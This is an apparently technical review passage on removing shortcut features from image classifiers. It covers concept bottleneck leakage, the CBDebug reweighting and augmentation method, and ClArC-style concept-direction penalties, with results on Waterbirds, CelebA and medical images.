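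Patches show what a concept responds to, whereas a phrase only names what it is supposed to respond to. People found the patches easier to judge. Two people reviewing the same model of the Waterbirds data agreed on 97.9% of the patches but only 51.4% of the phrases. On photographs of cats and dogs, the figures were 82.4% and 44.8%.

### How a deleted concept survives in the others

A deleted concept can still influence the prediction through *leakage*, which occurs when the scores of other concepts carry information about it. Suppose a scorer gives the same hooked beak a score of 0.8 when the background is water and 0.6 when it is land. Both scores are correct at a threshold of 0.5, so the scorer's measured accuracy is perfect. But the difference of 0.2 reveals the background, and a final layer with a large enough weight on "hooked beak" can use that difference even after someone has deleted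 "beach", "sea" and "lake".

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, gives a formal definition. Write $C_i$ for the true value of a concept, $\hat C_i$ for the model's representation of it, and *I* for mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Leakage between concepts means that

$$I(\hat C_i;C_j)>I(C_i;C_j).$$

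The score for "hooked beak" then contains more information about "beach" than a real hooked beak does. A real hooked beak is some legitimate evidence of a beach, since seabirds live by the sea. Scores can leak the class label in the same way.

High concept accuracy does not rule out leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a test that trains two simple classifiers to predict the label, one from the model's scores for the concepts least related to the task and the other from those concepts' true values. If the scores predict the label better, they must contain information besides the concepts. The same test would work for a ban if the classifiers predicted the forbidden background instead of the label.

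Some designs leak more than others. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) found strong leakage in a bottleneck that uses no human concept labels, because its final layer used class information in the continuous scores. Rounding each score to 0 or 1 partly fixes this, though *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls it an ad hoc way to restrict what passes through. In the example above, rounding turns both 0.8 and 0.6 into 1, so the score no longer varies with the background. Rounding would not help if the scorer missed most hooked beaks over land, because the rounded scores would still differ with the background.

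A low leakage figure can also mislead. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage as how much more information about the label the concept scores contained than the true concepts did. Leakage was 0.052 for a standard bottleneck and 0.108 for the leakiest of four designs. It was 0.002 for a design called ECBM, but only because ECBM predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts. Deleting a concept from such a model may leave its predictions unchanged.

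Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is worth keeping, because lists of concepts are usually incomplete and a model confined to an incomplete list predicts poorly. With only 22 concepts for recognising bird species, a bottleneck with very little leakage reached 47.6% accuracy. A second model, with 500 extra unnamed numbers in its bottleneck and an additional training loss for predicting correctly when someone had filled in the true concept values, reached 73.3%. This leaky model still used the named concepts in much the same way as the first. For a given species, about 4.3 of its five largest weights matched those of the first model, nearly the same overlap as between two runs of the first model.

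That is a good argument for models that people correct one score at a time, but it doesn't help much with banning a concept. Nobody knows what the 500 numbers encode, and if some of them encode the background, deleting "beach" leaves them in place. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that shortcuts are a legitimate concern, but treats them as a general problem of neural networks and does not try to solve it.

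### What happened when six people deleted concepts

Enouen and Galhotra asked six computer science graduate students to mark concepts that seemed irrelevant or misleading. Each student reviewed a patch model and a word model for two tasks, Waterbirds and MetaShift. MetaShift is a collection of cat and dog photographs in which an indoor or outdoor setting serves as the shortcut. The researchers had trained every model from three random starting points, and two students reviewed each version.

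With word concepts on Waterbirds, deletion lowered the model's worst-group accuracy from 25.8% to 13.9%. As in the gull example, the model had probably learned little besides the background, so deleting a few of its 10 to 30 phrases removed much of what it relied on. The patch model had far more concepts left after deletion, and its worst-group accuracy rose slightly, from 71.9% to 74.4%.

The natural next step is to retrain, so that the final layer can find new weights for the remaining concepts. Ordinary retraining raised the word model to 33.2%, but much of the fault came back. Before deletion, the phrases with the largest weights for "landbird" included "forest" and "tree". After deletion and retraining they included "bamboo". For "waterbird", "beach", "harbor" and "lake" had gone and "water" had appeared. In the cat and dog model, "bedroom" took the place of "bookcase". The training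 photographs still linked the label to the setting, so any remaining concept that captured the setting was useful. (Ordinary networks can also replace one shortcut with another.)

For the patch model, retraining undid most of the small gain from deletion and left worst-group accuracy at 72.5%.

### Breaking the link in the training data

Enouen and Galhotra propose CBDebug, which uses the model's own scores for concepts a person has deleted as irrelevant, such as "beach" and "lake", to find the training images that contain them. It can then change the training data so that these concepts no longer predict the label. Its three steps are label, reweight and augment.

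The labelling step runs the concept scorer on every training image and records the scores of the marked concepts. These scores replace the background labels that someone would otherwise have to supply by hand.

The reweighting step estimates how common each combination of label and background would be if the two were unrelated. Take 100 birds:

| | Actual number | Number if unrelated | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
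| Waterbirds on water | 45 | 25 | 25/45 ≈ 0.56 |
| Waterbirds on land | 5 | 25 | 25/5 = 5 |
| Landbirds on land | 45 | 25 | 25/45 ≈ 0.56 |
| Landbirds on water | 5 | 25 | 25/5 = 5 |

Half the birds are waterbirds and half the backgrounds are water, so if bird type and background were independent, each group would contain a quarter of the birds. An image with a weight of 5 counts five times as much in the training loss as an image with a weight of 1. After weighting, each group counts as 25 birds and the background no longer predicts the label.

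Real concept scores are continuous and there are many of them, so the method can't simply count groups. It makes a copy of the data in which it shuffles the labels at random, which breaks any link between label and scores. A classifier then learns to tell shuffled pairs from real ones. If η is its estimated probability that a pair comes from the shuffled copy, the weight is

$$u=\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}.$$

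The waterbird-on-land pair appears 25 times in the shuffled copy and 5 times in the real data. A perfect classifier would give η = 25/30, so the weight would be (25/30)/(5/30) = 5, as in the table.

The weights are less exact in practice. For one randomly chosen participant, Enouen and Galhotra report average weights of 7.1 for the 56 waterbirds on land, 0.6 for the 1,057 waterbirds on water, 2.9 for the 184 landbirds on water and 1.1 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Full independence would require weights of about 14.7, 0.27, 5.2 and 0.78, in the same order. The reported weights reduce the share of waterbirds on water from 95% to about 61% and raise the share of landbirds on water from 5% to about 12%. The link between bird type and background is much weaker but remains, probably because the scores of a few marked concepts are a noisy substitute for true background labels.

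The last step, augmentation, changes the images that follow the shortcut. The lower an image's weight, the more likely the method is to add an unwanted concept to it while keeping its label. For example, it may add bamboo to an image of a waterbird on water, which makes bamboo less useful as a sign of landbirds. For word models, the method blends 75% of the original image with 25% of a picture of the concept. For patch models, it pastes in patches that strongly activate the concept.

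Retraining with the new weights and images then updates the whole network in the patch model, but only the final layer in the word model. Any leakage in the word model's concept scores therefore remains, and retraining only makes the final layer less likely to use it.

### How much CBDebug improved the models

The table shows worst-group accuracy, with the standard deviation over the six sessions. For the original models, the average covers the three starting points.

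| Method | Words, Waterbirds | Words, MetaShift | Patches, Waterbirds | Patches, MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 25.8% ± 3.0 | 84.5% ± 2.2 | 71.9% ± 2.7 | 52.4% ± 2.0 |
| Deletion | 13.9% ± 15.8 | 73.9% ± 15.0 | 74.4% ± 2.2 | 55.0% ± 2.6 |
| Deletion and ordinary retraining | 33.2% ± 6.4 | 84.4% ± 2.7 | 72.5% ± 1.0 | 53.3% ± 2.1 |
| ProtoPDebug | not applicable | not applicable | 71.6% ± 1.9 | 52.4% ± 1.4 |
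| Reweighting without augmentation | 55.6% ± 15.2 | 87.3% ± 1.8 | 74.2% ± 4.8 | 56.1% ± 1.3 |
| Augmentation without reweighting | 25.9% ± 11.4 | 86.3% ± 4.5 | 75.5% ± 2.9 | 55.6% ± 3.3 |
| CBDebug | 51.9% ± 16.2 | 89.3% ± 1.3 | 79.4% ± 4.3 | 57.3% ± 3.1 |

CBDebug doubled the word model's average worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 52%, but that is little better than guessing between two classes. Results also varied widely across the six sessions, with a standard deviation of 16.2 points, so a developer who runs the method once could get a result far from 52%. The standard error of the average is about 16.2/√6 ≈ 6.6 points. The lead of 18.7 points over ordinary retraining is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain, especially because the six sessions shared three starting models.

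Reweighting alone did slightly better than the full method in that column, and its average accuracy was also higher, at 80.0% compared with 73.6%. Augmentation helped in the other three columns, most clearly for patches on Waterbirds, where average accuracy also rose from 92.3% to 93.7%.

Other methods reduce reliance on shortcuts without human feedback, so comparing against them helps show what the feedback added. Enouen and Galhotra tried two of these methods on the patch model. One made no difference on Waterbirds, and the other, Learning from Failure, reached 75.4%, which is about as good as deleting the concepts people had marked and 4 points below CBDebug.

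*Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* (2022) introduced ProtoPDebug, the main earlier method for patches. A person clicks on a patch that looks like a shortcut, and the method stores a cut-out of it. Further training penalises the network whenever its concepts respond to the stored cut-outs. One click can replace several pixel masks, because a single patch concept may respond to the same background in many images. The penalty acts on the concept scorer, so it cannot be used with the word model, where only the final layer is trained.

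In Enouen and Galhotra's tests, ProtoPDebug had no measurable effect. One plausible reason is that a network can learn to ignore the stored cut-outs while the rest of the background still predicts the label. But Enouen and Galhotra developed a rival method, and they tested ProtoPDebug on a network it wasn't designed for, so their result doesn't show that the approach fails in general.

### Feedback from a language model

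Enouen and Galhotra also gave the lists of phrases to GPT-3.5-turbo, which was already an old model in 2025. They told it to mark a concept as spurious if it was not a physical attribute of the object and might occur with the label only because of how the data was collected. It marked more concepts than the students did.

This made it easy to test two more data sets, CelebA and ISIC. CelebA contains face photographs, and gender is again the shortcut for predicting blond or dark hair. ISIC contains skin lesion images, and its shortcuts include rulers, ink markings and coloured patches. ISIC has too many groups for worst-group accuracy, so the table gives a score for ranking malignant cases above benign ones, where 0.5 is equivalent to random guessing.

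| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | MetaShift, worst group | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average | ISIC, ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 25.8% | 84.5% | 8.7% | 76.2% | 0.39 |
| Deletion | 2.5% | 79.6% | 6.5% | 19.9% | 0.42 |
| Deletion and ordinary retraining | 38.0% | 83.0% | 22.2% | 79.9% | 0.38 |
| Reweighting without augmentation | 61.9% | 84.1% | 53.3% | 73.9% | 0.53 |
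| CBDebug | 58.3% | 87.5% | 51.3% | 68.7% | 0.58 |

On Waterbirds and MetaShift, the results were about as good as with human feedback. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 8.7% to 51.3%, while average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%. Some loss of average accuracy is expected, because gender is a useful shortcut for most of the photographs. But reweighting alone was better on both measures, so part of the loss was avoidable.

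Deletion alone left the model with an average accuracy of 19.9% on CelebA, far worse than guessing between the two classes. The model was probably now calling nearly everyone blond.

The concepts in the corrected CelebA model are also hard to accept as reasons. For dark hair, the five largest weights belonged to "dark color", "granite", "mirror", "eyebrow" and "house". "Granite" may stand for a dark, speckled texture or reflect something about the backgrounds. A reviewer would have good reason to delete several of these phrases in another round. The corrected bird model looks better, with phrases such as "duck-like body" and "hawk-like body", though it too gives large weights to "orange eyes" and "orange nape" for waterbirds.

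### Editing without retraining

Retraining takes time, and some researchers have looked for ways to calculate its result directly. Hu, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Editable Concept Bottleneck Models*, use influence functions, which estimate how a model's trained weights would change if the training data changed. For the final layer, the estimate is

$$\hat f_{\text{new}}\approx\hat f-H^{-1}\sum_i\nabla_f L\big(\hat f(\bar c_i),y_i\big).$$

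Here $\bar c_i$ stands for the concept scores of image *i* with the deleted concept set to zero, and $y_i$ is the label. The gradient shows which changes to the weights would reduce the loss *L* without the deleted concept. *H* describes the curvature of the loss and determines how far the weights move. The method first updates the concept scorer in a similar way, then updates the final layer with this single step.

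The approximation performs almost as well as full retraining and is much faster. When Hu and colleagues removed one of the ten concepts on the knee X-rays, full retraining took 259 minutes and reached an F1 score, which balances false alarms against missed cases, of 0.845. The edit took 2.4 minutes and reached 0.840. On bird photographs with ten concepts removed, retraining took 87 minutes and reached 0.781, while the edit took 0.6 minutes and reached 0.779. *Controllable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) extended the method and applied ten edits in a row to a model with deliberately corrupted concepts. The edited model showed a small gap to full retraining from the start, but the gap did not grow.

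These results provide little evidence about bans, because Hu and colleagues chose the concepts to remove at random. The edit also approximates ordinary retraining on the same data, the procedure that introduced "bamboo" as a replacement, so an accurate edit would produce the same replacement, only faster. The formula could perhaps be combined with the weights from CBDebug to approximate retraining on balanced data, but neither group of researchers tested this.

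When Lin and colleagues removed the ten most influential of 112 bird concepts, the F1 score fell by only a little over 0.025, which shows how easily other concepts can compensate. If one of the ten had been a shortcut, the remaining concepts might still have supplied much of the same information.

### Bottlenecks fitted to an existing network

Many networks in use have no concept layer at all. A developer can fit a bottleneck to such a network, edit the bottleneck, and train the network to match it. In 2025, Xiong, Dong and colleagues, in *Intervening in Black Box*, automated this procedure:

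1. Find the classes that the network confuses most often, using validation images.
2. Fit a small bottleneck, with concepts suggested by a language model, that reproduces the network's outputs for those classes.
3. Find the concepts that count against the correct class or in favour of a wrong one, and set their weights for that class to zero.
4. Train the original network to imitate the edited bottleneck on the confused classes and its own earlier outputs on the others.

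Accuracy improved on all five data sets, by up to 2.64 percentage points, though usually by less than 1.5. In a control experiment with two networks and three data sets, Xiong and colleagues deleted randomly chosen concepts instead. Accuracy rose by an average of 0.30 points across the six combinations, compared with 0.72 points when they deleted the concepts the method selected. About two fifths of the gain did not depend on which concepts were deleted. Some of that part may come from step 4, which trains the network on the validation images.

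They also asked 30 volunteers to rate the deleted concepts, and most ratings tended to support the view that the confused classes shared these features. For example, a prominent structure in the centre of a flower had led the network to mistake one species for another. Such features are real, though confusing, and removing them is a different task from banning a shortcut. The procedure looks for concepts that cause errors on validation images. If those images contain the same shortcut as the training data, the shortcut mostly produces correct answers, so the procedure has no basis for removing it.

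Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *ANYBOTTLE*, fit a bottleneck with as few concepts as possible to an existing classifier. Their method starts from a large pool of unnamed patterns and repeatedly adds the one that best explains where the bottleneck still disagrees with the classifier. On five of six image data sets, it needed 16 to 60 times fewer concepts than a simple classifier that used the whole pool, with little or no loss of accuracy. The researchers state that if the original classifier relies on a shortcut, the bottleneck will reproduce it. They expect a short list to make the shortcut easier for a person to notice. This is plausible, but they did not test it. Deleting the concept from the bottleneck would leave the original classifier unchanged.

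### One ban for all classes

CBDebug assumes that an unwanted concept is unwanted for every class, so users cannot delete "water" for gulls and keep it for another class where it is valid evidence. This limitation hardly matters with two classes and one shortcut, but in a medical model with many diagnoses, the same sign may be essential for one diagnosis and irrelevant to another.

Setting a concept's final-layer weight to zero for only one class may not remove its effect, because each class has its own weights and the prediction depends on how the class scores compare. If "beach" adds 1 to the score for waterbirds and subtracts 1 from the score for landbirds, it shifts the comparison by 2. Setting the waterbird weight to zero still leaves a shift of 1, and retraining could restore the full effect by changing the landbird weight to −2. *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* describes a study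 in which people reviewed the ten concepts with the largest weights for a single class, and Xiong and colleagues also delete concepts class by class. A penalty on a concept direction inside an ordinary network can also target a single class.

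## Penalising a concept direction inside an ordinary network

The hidden layers of an ordinary network contain hundreds or thousands of unnamed numbers. A concept such as "beach" usually shifts many of them at once, so there is no single "beach" score for a developer to delete. If the concept shifts them in roughly the same way in every image, that shift is a concept direction, and a developer can change the rest of the network so that movement along it no longer affects the output.

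In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019) used this idea to build a family of corrections called Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC). P-ClArC removes the concept from the activations, while A-ClArC adds it to all of them during further training. In 2023, Dreyer and colleagues introduced RR-ClArC, which penalises the network for responding to the concept. All three start from an already trained network. They need yes-or-no concept labels for a sample of images but no masks, so they can also handle a shortcut that has no outline, such as brightness.

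### Fitting the direction

As in the TCAV formula, *a*(*x*) stands for the activations of image *x* in a hidden layer, *h* for the rest of the network and *v* for the concept direction. The usual way to find *v* is to train a linear classifier that separates activations with the concept from activations without it, and to use the classifier's weights as the direction. The alternative is a correlation-based fit:

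$$v=\sum_x\big(a(x)-\bar a\big)\,(t_x-\bar t)$$

Here $t_x$ is 1 if image *x* contains the concept and 0 if it does not, and the bars mark averages. A neuron gets a large weight if its activation rises and falls with the concept. With yes-or-no labels, *v* points from the average activation without the concept to the average activation with it.

All the example images should come from one class. Suppose half the photographs of tench, a kind of fish, have a timestamp and no other photographs do. If the examples without a timestamp came from other classes, the fitted direction would mix "timestamp" with "fish". Delzer and Bender compare tench only with tench for this reason.

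A layer with two neurons is enough to show how the corrections work. Let *t* be the forbidden concept and *n* some other signal, such as valid evidence of shape. Neuron 1 responds to both and neuron 2 only to *n*, so the activations are (*t* + *n*, *n*).

| | *n* = 0 | *n* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Without the concept | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| With the concept | (1, 0) | (2, 1) |

Adding the concept always moves the activations by (1, 0), so that is the concept's true direction. If the network's output is the sum of the two activations, adding the concept raises the output by 1 in every image.

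### Removing, adding or penalising

P-ClArC inserts an extra step after the chosen layer, which moves every activation along *v* to the same place:

$$a'=a-v\,\big(v\cdot(a-z)\big)$$

The direction *v* has length 1, and *z* is the average activation of images without the concept. In the example, *z* is (0.5, 0.5), so the step turns (2, 1) into (0.5, 1). Neuron 1 is now 0.5 for every image, and the output no longer depends on the concept. The step requires no training, but it also changes the activations of images that never contained the concept, such as (1, 1), and erases any other information neuron 1 carried. Anders and colleagues call it a strong assumption that all other concepts lie at right angles to *v*.

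A-ClArC uses the same formula, but *z* is the average activation of images *with* the concept, here (1.5, 0.5). The developer applies the formula only while fine-tuning the later layers. Every training image then appears to contain the concept, so the concept no longer helps predict the label.

This correction is indirect and, as the example suggests, may be incomplete. If neuron 1 is 1.5 for every training image, its weight only adds a constant to the output. Shrinking that weight then does little to improve the fit to the labels, and the network may respond to the concept again once the added activations are removed. Anders and colleagues shifted only some images of the other class in their two-dimensional illustration. The concept therefore still varied without predicting the label, so the network could fit the labels better by ignoring it.

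RR-ClArC penalises the response directly. It fine-tunes the network with the loss

$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,\big(\nabla h(a(x))\cdot v\big)^2.$$

The expression in brackets is the sensitivity used to compute the TCAV score. In the example, the gradient is (1, 1) and the direction is (1, 0), so the penalty before weighting is 1² = 1. It falls to zero only when the output stops depending on neuron 1. This is the squared-gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues, applied to a hidden layer instead of the pixels.

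The layers up to and including the chosen one must stay frozen during this training. Otherwise, it could move the concept to a different direction, and penalising *v* would have no effect.

### When the classifier finds the wrong direction

All of this depends on having the right *v*, and the usual way of fitting it, with a linear classifier, can give a badly wrong direction. The classifier finds the combination of neurons that best separates the two groups. In the example this is (1, −1), because neuron 1 minus neuron 2 is (*t* + *n*) − *n* = *t*, which is 1 with the concept and 0 without it. Neuron 2 does not respond to the concept at all, but the classifier uses it to cancel *n*.

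For detecting the concept, (1, −1) is perfect, but a ban along this direction fails. The output that sums both neurons has the gradient (1, 1), so its penalty is

$$\big(1\times1+1\times(-1)\big)^2=0,$$

although the concept still raises the output by 1. P-ClArC fails in the same way, because this output does not vary along (1, −1) and removing that direction leaves it unchanged.

The result is even worse for a network that already ignores the concept, such as one whose output is neuron 2 alone. Its gradient is (0, 1), so the penalty along (1, −1) is 1. Projecting out (1, −1) changes the weights from (0, 1) to (½, ½), and the output becomes *n* + *t*/2 plus a constant, so the network now uses the shortcut that the correction was supposed to remove.

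The correlation-based fit avoids this if *n* is independent of the concept. Its two components are

$$\operatorname{cov}(t+n,\,t)=\operatorname{var}(t)+\operatorname{cov}(n,t)\quad\text{and}\quad\operatorname{cov}(n,t).$$

Independence makes cov(*n*, *t*) zero, which leaves (var(*t*), 0), a vector along (1, 0). For the four images, the average activation is (1.5, 0.5) with the concept and (0.5, 0.5) without it, so the difference is also (1, 0). The network that sums both neurons now gets a penalty of 1, and the sound network gets 0.

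This fit also tilts when *n* and the concept are not independent. If *n* is 1 in three quarters of the images with the concept but only one quarter of those without it, the difference between the averages is (1.5, 0.5).

In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) prove that shared noise tilts classifier directions in a more general version of this example. They also point out that differences in scale between neurons can distort these directions. If one neuron's values become 1,000 times larger, the concept moves that neuron 1,000 times further, but an unpenalised logistic regression makes its weight 1,000 times smaller. Rescaling the activations before fitting the classifier helps, though researchers often skip this step.

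The two kinds of fit are not always different. *Concept activation vectors* (2025) shows that several fitting methods become equivalent when there are equally many examples with and without the concept. For ridge regression, which fits a linear classifier with a penalty λ on large weights, this also requires a large λ. In the two-neuron example, ridge regression gives the direction

$$\Big(1,\;-\frac{V}{V+\lambda}\Big),$$

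where *V* is the variance of *n*. With no penalty this is (1, −1), and as λ grows it approaches (1, 0). A developer who chooses λ for the cleanest separation will therefore tend to choose the wrong direction.

Dreyer and colleagues measured the tilt in real networks by adding a shortcut to images and recording how the activations moved. For the standard image network VGG-16, the cosine similarity between this movement and the fitted direction (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle) was over 0.9 for the correlation-based fit and under 0.6 for the classifiers. On three of the four data sets, heat maps of where each direction responded looked about equally convincing for both kinds of fit, so they did not reveal the problem.

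Whether a correction works can depend on how the direction is fitted. Pahde and colleagues trained another network, ResNet-18, on skin images with a timestamp on some melanomas, then corrected it with RR-ClArC. On test images that all had the timestamp, accuracy was 54% before correction, 59% after correction with a common type of classifier direction, and 73% with the correlation-based direction. On clean images, the correlation-based direction lowered accuracy more, from 84% to 76%, compared with 82% for the classifier direction. On brightened hand X-rays, the best classifier direction did better for this network, reaching 74% against 67% for the correlation-based direction. The researchers suspect that other useful signals were correlated with brightness in those images, which would break the independence condition.

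### Directions compared with pixel masks

Dreyer and colleagues provided the founding comparison between these corrections and masks. They used three networks and four data sets, each with a different shortcut:

- In hand X-rays sorted into five age groups, they brightened 20% of the images in one group.
- In skin lesion images, they hid a text message in the lowest bits of the colour values of some melanoma images. The change is barely visible.
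- In ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they put a timestamp on half the tench images. To strengthen the shortcut, they also added it to 0.1% of all images and relabelled those as tench.
- In CelebA, they used an existing pattern, the rarity of blond hair among people wearing collars.

They fine-tuned every network, including the uncorrected one, for ten epochs and used the correlation-based fit for all directions. Each cell below gives VGG-16's accuracy on clean test images, followed by its accuracy on biased ones. For the first three data sets, the biased images all had the shortcut inserted, whatever their class. For CelebA, the biased images were photographs of people with collars.

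| Correction | Hand X-rays | Skin lesions | ImageNet | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.8% / 49.8% | 76.2% / 34.9% | 68.7% / 43.5% | 93.7% / 82.8% |
| Pixel masks | 78.8% / 49.8% | 76.7% / 42.8% | 68.6% / 49.6% | 93.7% / 91.2% |
| P-ClArC | 78.9% / 77.4% | 75.1% / 49.0% | 68.3% / 62.6% | 56.6% / 60.8% |
| A-ClArC | 77.8% / 69.0% | 75.2% / 49.5% | 67.7% / 60.9% | 93.0% / 90.4% |
| RR-ClArC | 78.8% / 77.7% | 74.3% / 57.0% | 68.5% / 62.6% | 93.6% / 92.6% |

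The contrast was most striking on the hand X-rays, where masks left accuracy on brightened images at 49.8% and RR-ClArC raised it to 77.7%, almost the same as on clean images. Masks were at a disadvantage in this test because brightening affects every pixel. The mask therefore covered the whole image, and the penalty discouraged the network from using the hand as well as the brightness. The best penalty strength found was so low that the network's measured sensitivity to brightness did not change. The result shows a limit of masks, and any method that could represent brightness separately would have had the same advantage.

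Masks did help a little with the hidden message, although they covered the whole image there too. This is possibly because the message consists only of tiny changes in pixel values, and penalising the gradient everywhere makes a network less sensitive to such changes.

The timestamp and the collar make fairer comparisons because they have outlines. On ImageNet, RR-ClArC beat the mask-based correction by 5 to 13 points across the three networks. On CelebA it led by only 0.6 to 2 points, well within the margin of error. No one had drawn masks for the collars, so Dreyer and colleagues generated them from heat maps of the concept direction. A direction fitted from yes-or-no labels can therefore also supply the masks for a pixel-level correction.

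Across all twelve combinations of network and data set, RR-ClArC had the highest accuracy on biased images, tying once with P-ClArC. It mostly reduced accuracy on clean images only slightly for VGG-16, but the drop reached 5.5 points for EfficientNet-B0 on skin lesions. P-ClArC was much less predictable. It nearly matched RR-ClArC on the hand X-rays with VGG-16, but on the skin lesions it reduced EfficientNet-B0's clean accuracy from 84.2% to 19.7%, presumably because valid evidence overlapped with the direction it removed.

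RR-ClArC did not fully remove the hidden message's effect. In VGG-16, the average size of the sensitivity along the fitted direction fell by 97%, yet accuracy was still 17 points lower on images with the message than on clean ones. One possible explanation is that the message also moves the activations in directions that *v* does not cover. Another is that the gradient describes only small movements, a weakness that Ghitu and colleagues addressed for pixels. Anders and colleagues, three of whom later helped develop RR-ClArC, warned in 2019 that adding an explanation penalty to the loss does not guarantee a corrected model. That warning also applies to RR-ClArC.

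In VGG-16, RR-ClArC increased training time by about 20%, compared with 73% for the mask penalty, because it calculates gradients only back to the chosen layer. The developer has to choose that layer, and Dreyer and colleagues describe the best choice as an open question. They used the last convolutional layer, but simple concepts such as colour often appear in earlier layers.

Delzer and Bender later included P-ClArC and RR-ClArC in their scarce-data tests. Corrections based on explanations generally did better than the alternatives, and the most consistent of them was *counterfactual knowledge distillation*. It uses an image generator to edit training images and adds the edited versions to the training data, rather than using a concept direction. The ClArC methods depend on labels for the shortcut, which are difficult to obtain when almost no images contradict it.

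### A ban for one class

A timestamp is no evidence for a tench, but the shapes of digits are good evidence for a digital clock. P-ClArC and A-ClArC change the activations before the network has chosen a class, so they affect both. RR-ClArC can treat them differently because each class has its own score and therefore its own gradient:

$$L_{\text{RR}}=\Big(\nabla_a\big[m\cdot h(a(x))\big]\cdot v\Big)^2$$

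Here *h* gives a list of class scores, and *m* is a list with one number per class. To ban the timestamp only for tench, the developer sets the tench entry of *m* to 1 and all others to 0. The penalty then does not apply to how the "digital clock" score responds to digits.

For a ban in all classes, the obvious choice is to set every entry to 1, but opposite effects can cancel. If the concept adds 1 to one class score and subtracts 1 from another, the sum does not change and the penalty is zero. Dreyer and colleagues instead give each entry a random sign for every image. If $s_i$ is the sensitivity of class *i*, the average penalty becomes

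$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\textstyle\sum_i m_i s_i\big)^2\Big]=\sum_i s_i^2,$$

because the products of different classes average out to zero. This sum is zero only if no class score responds to the concept.

To test the class-specific ban, Dreyer and colleagues picked the 20 ImageNet classes whose scores rose most when they added a timestamp, including "digital clock" and "scoreboard". In VGG-16, P-ClArC and A-ClArC clearly reduced accuracy on clean images of these classes. RR-ClArC preserved accuracy when limited to tench, but reduced it about as much as the other two methods when applied to all classes. In ResNet-18, P-ClArC instead improved accuracy on the related classes. It moves every image to the same average value along *v*, so it adds some of the concept to images that had less than average.

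As in a concept bottleneck model, a ban that covers only one class is incomplete, because the timestamp may still lower another fish's score. A swap test on the final prediction would detect this.

### Taking the concept from another network

Fitting a direction within one class requires images of that class without the shortcut. Color-MNIST has no such images, because every training image of a digit has that digit's colour. *Concept Distillation* (Gupta, Saini and Narayanan, 2023) therefore takes its examples from outside the training data. To define "colour", it compares plain colour patches to random shapes.

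A network that has always seen colour and digit together may not represent them separately, so they borrow the concept from a *teacher*, a large network that has learned from many unlabelled images. A small additional network translates the teacher's activations into those of the network they want to correct, the *student*. They fit the direction to the translated activations, using 50 to 150 example images, and then fine-tune the student with the concept loss

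$$L_C=\big|\cos(\nabla L,\,v)\big|.$$

*L* can be the ordinary task loss. For hidden layers, Gupta and colleagues replace it with the average squared distance between an image's activations and several typical activation patterns for its class. The concept loss is zero when the gradient is at right angles to the concept direction.

They tested this on Color-MNIST with reversed colours and on a harder version in which each digit has its own texture. Guessing gives 10%.

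| Training method | Colour shortcut | Texture shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.1% | 11.2% |
| Contextual decomposition, from Rieger and colleagues | 31.0% | 10.2% |
| Concept loss without a teacher | 27.0% | 38.7% |
| Concept loss with a teacher | 41.8% | 48.8% |
| Concept loss with a teacher, plus a pixel-level penalty | 50.9% | 56.6% |

Penalising single pixels did not help with texture, because texture is a pattern across many pixels. The concept loss helped with both shortcuts, though even the best network misclassified more than 40% of the digits. On photographs of faces, where age was the shortcut for gender, the concept loss raised accuracy from 56.9% to 63.0% on test images that reversed the link between the two. A rival method reached 61.3%, with a spread of 3.3 points between runs.

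The teacher has to be reasonably free of the shortcut. When Gupta and colleagues used teachers trained on increasingly biased colours, the student's accuracy fell from 40.5% with 5% bias to 23.2% with 90% bias, which was lower than its accuracy with no teacher.

A weakness of the cosine is that it ignores the gradient's length, so a network can reduce the loss by responding more strongly to everything else. If the gradient grows from (1, 1) to (1, 10), its cosine with the concept direction (1, 0) falls from 0.71 to 0.10, while the response to the concept stays the same. The concept does count for less relative to other evidence, but RR-ClArC's squared penalty would not fall.

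### Successors in medical imaging

These methods suit medicine because equipment often leaves traces that nobody can outline. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) looks for and corrects shortcuts in electrocardiograms as well as images. Its test cases include timestamps, pacemakers and static noise in the heart recordings.

Corbetta, Six Dijkstra and colleagues (2025), in *In-hoc Concept Representations to Regularise Deep Learning in Medical Imaging*, reverse the aim. Instead of pushing a network away from a forbidden concept, they pull its activations towards the directions of valid ones:

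$$L=1-\cos\big(a(x),\,\Pi(a(x))\big)$$

Π(*a*) is the part of the activation that lies along the wanted directions. For diabetic eye disease, the wanted concept was the microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel of the retina. The researchers made examples by pasting microaneurysms from annotated images onto images of healthy retinas. For each example, they made a matching image with healthy tissue pasted in the same places. The two images therefore differed mainly in the concept, which helps approximate the independence that a good fit needs. The researchers made only 128 pairs, but each image had to combine patches from several source images, because patches from a single source gave directions that were hardly better than random.

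They then marked the training images with artificial symbols that matched the diagnosis, and swapped the symbols in the test images. Choosing the penalty strength on validation data with the same symbols produced almost no improvement. Reusing the strong penalty that had worked on simple synthetic pictures helped substantially. Other developers could likewise choose the strength using data to which they have added a shortcut themselves.

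Classifier directions did best on the retinal images, although Pahde and colleagues found otherwise when the aim was to forbid reliance on a concept. Corbetta and colleagues suggest that directions that separate images well are more useful for strengthening a concept. Pahde and colleagues also recommend classifier directions for detecting whether a concept is present.

The method helped much less on images from other hospitals. Without added symbols, average accuracy on five outside collections rose from 57.2% to 58.3% (guessing gives 50%), while accuracy on the original collection fell from 96.8% to 94.7%. In the largest network tested, the method hardly reduced reliance on the symbols.

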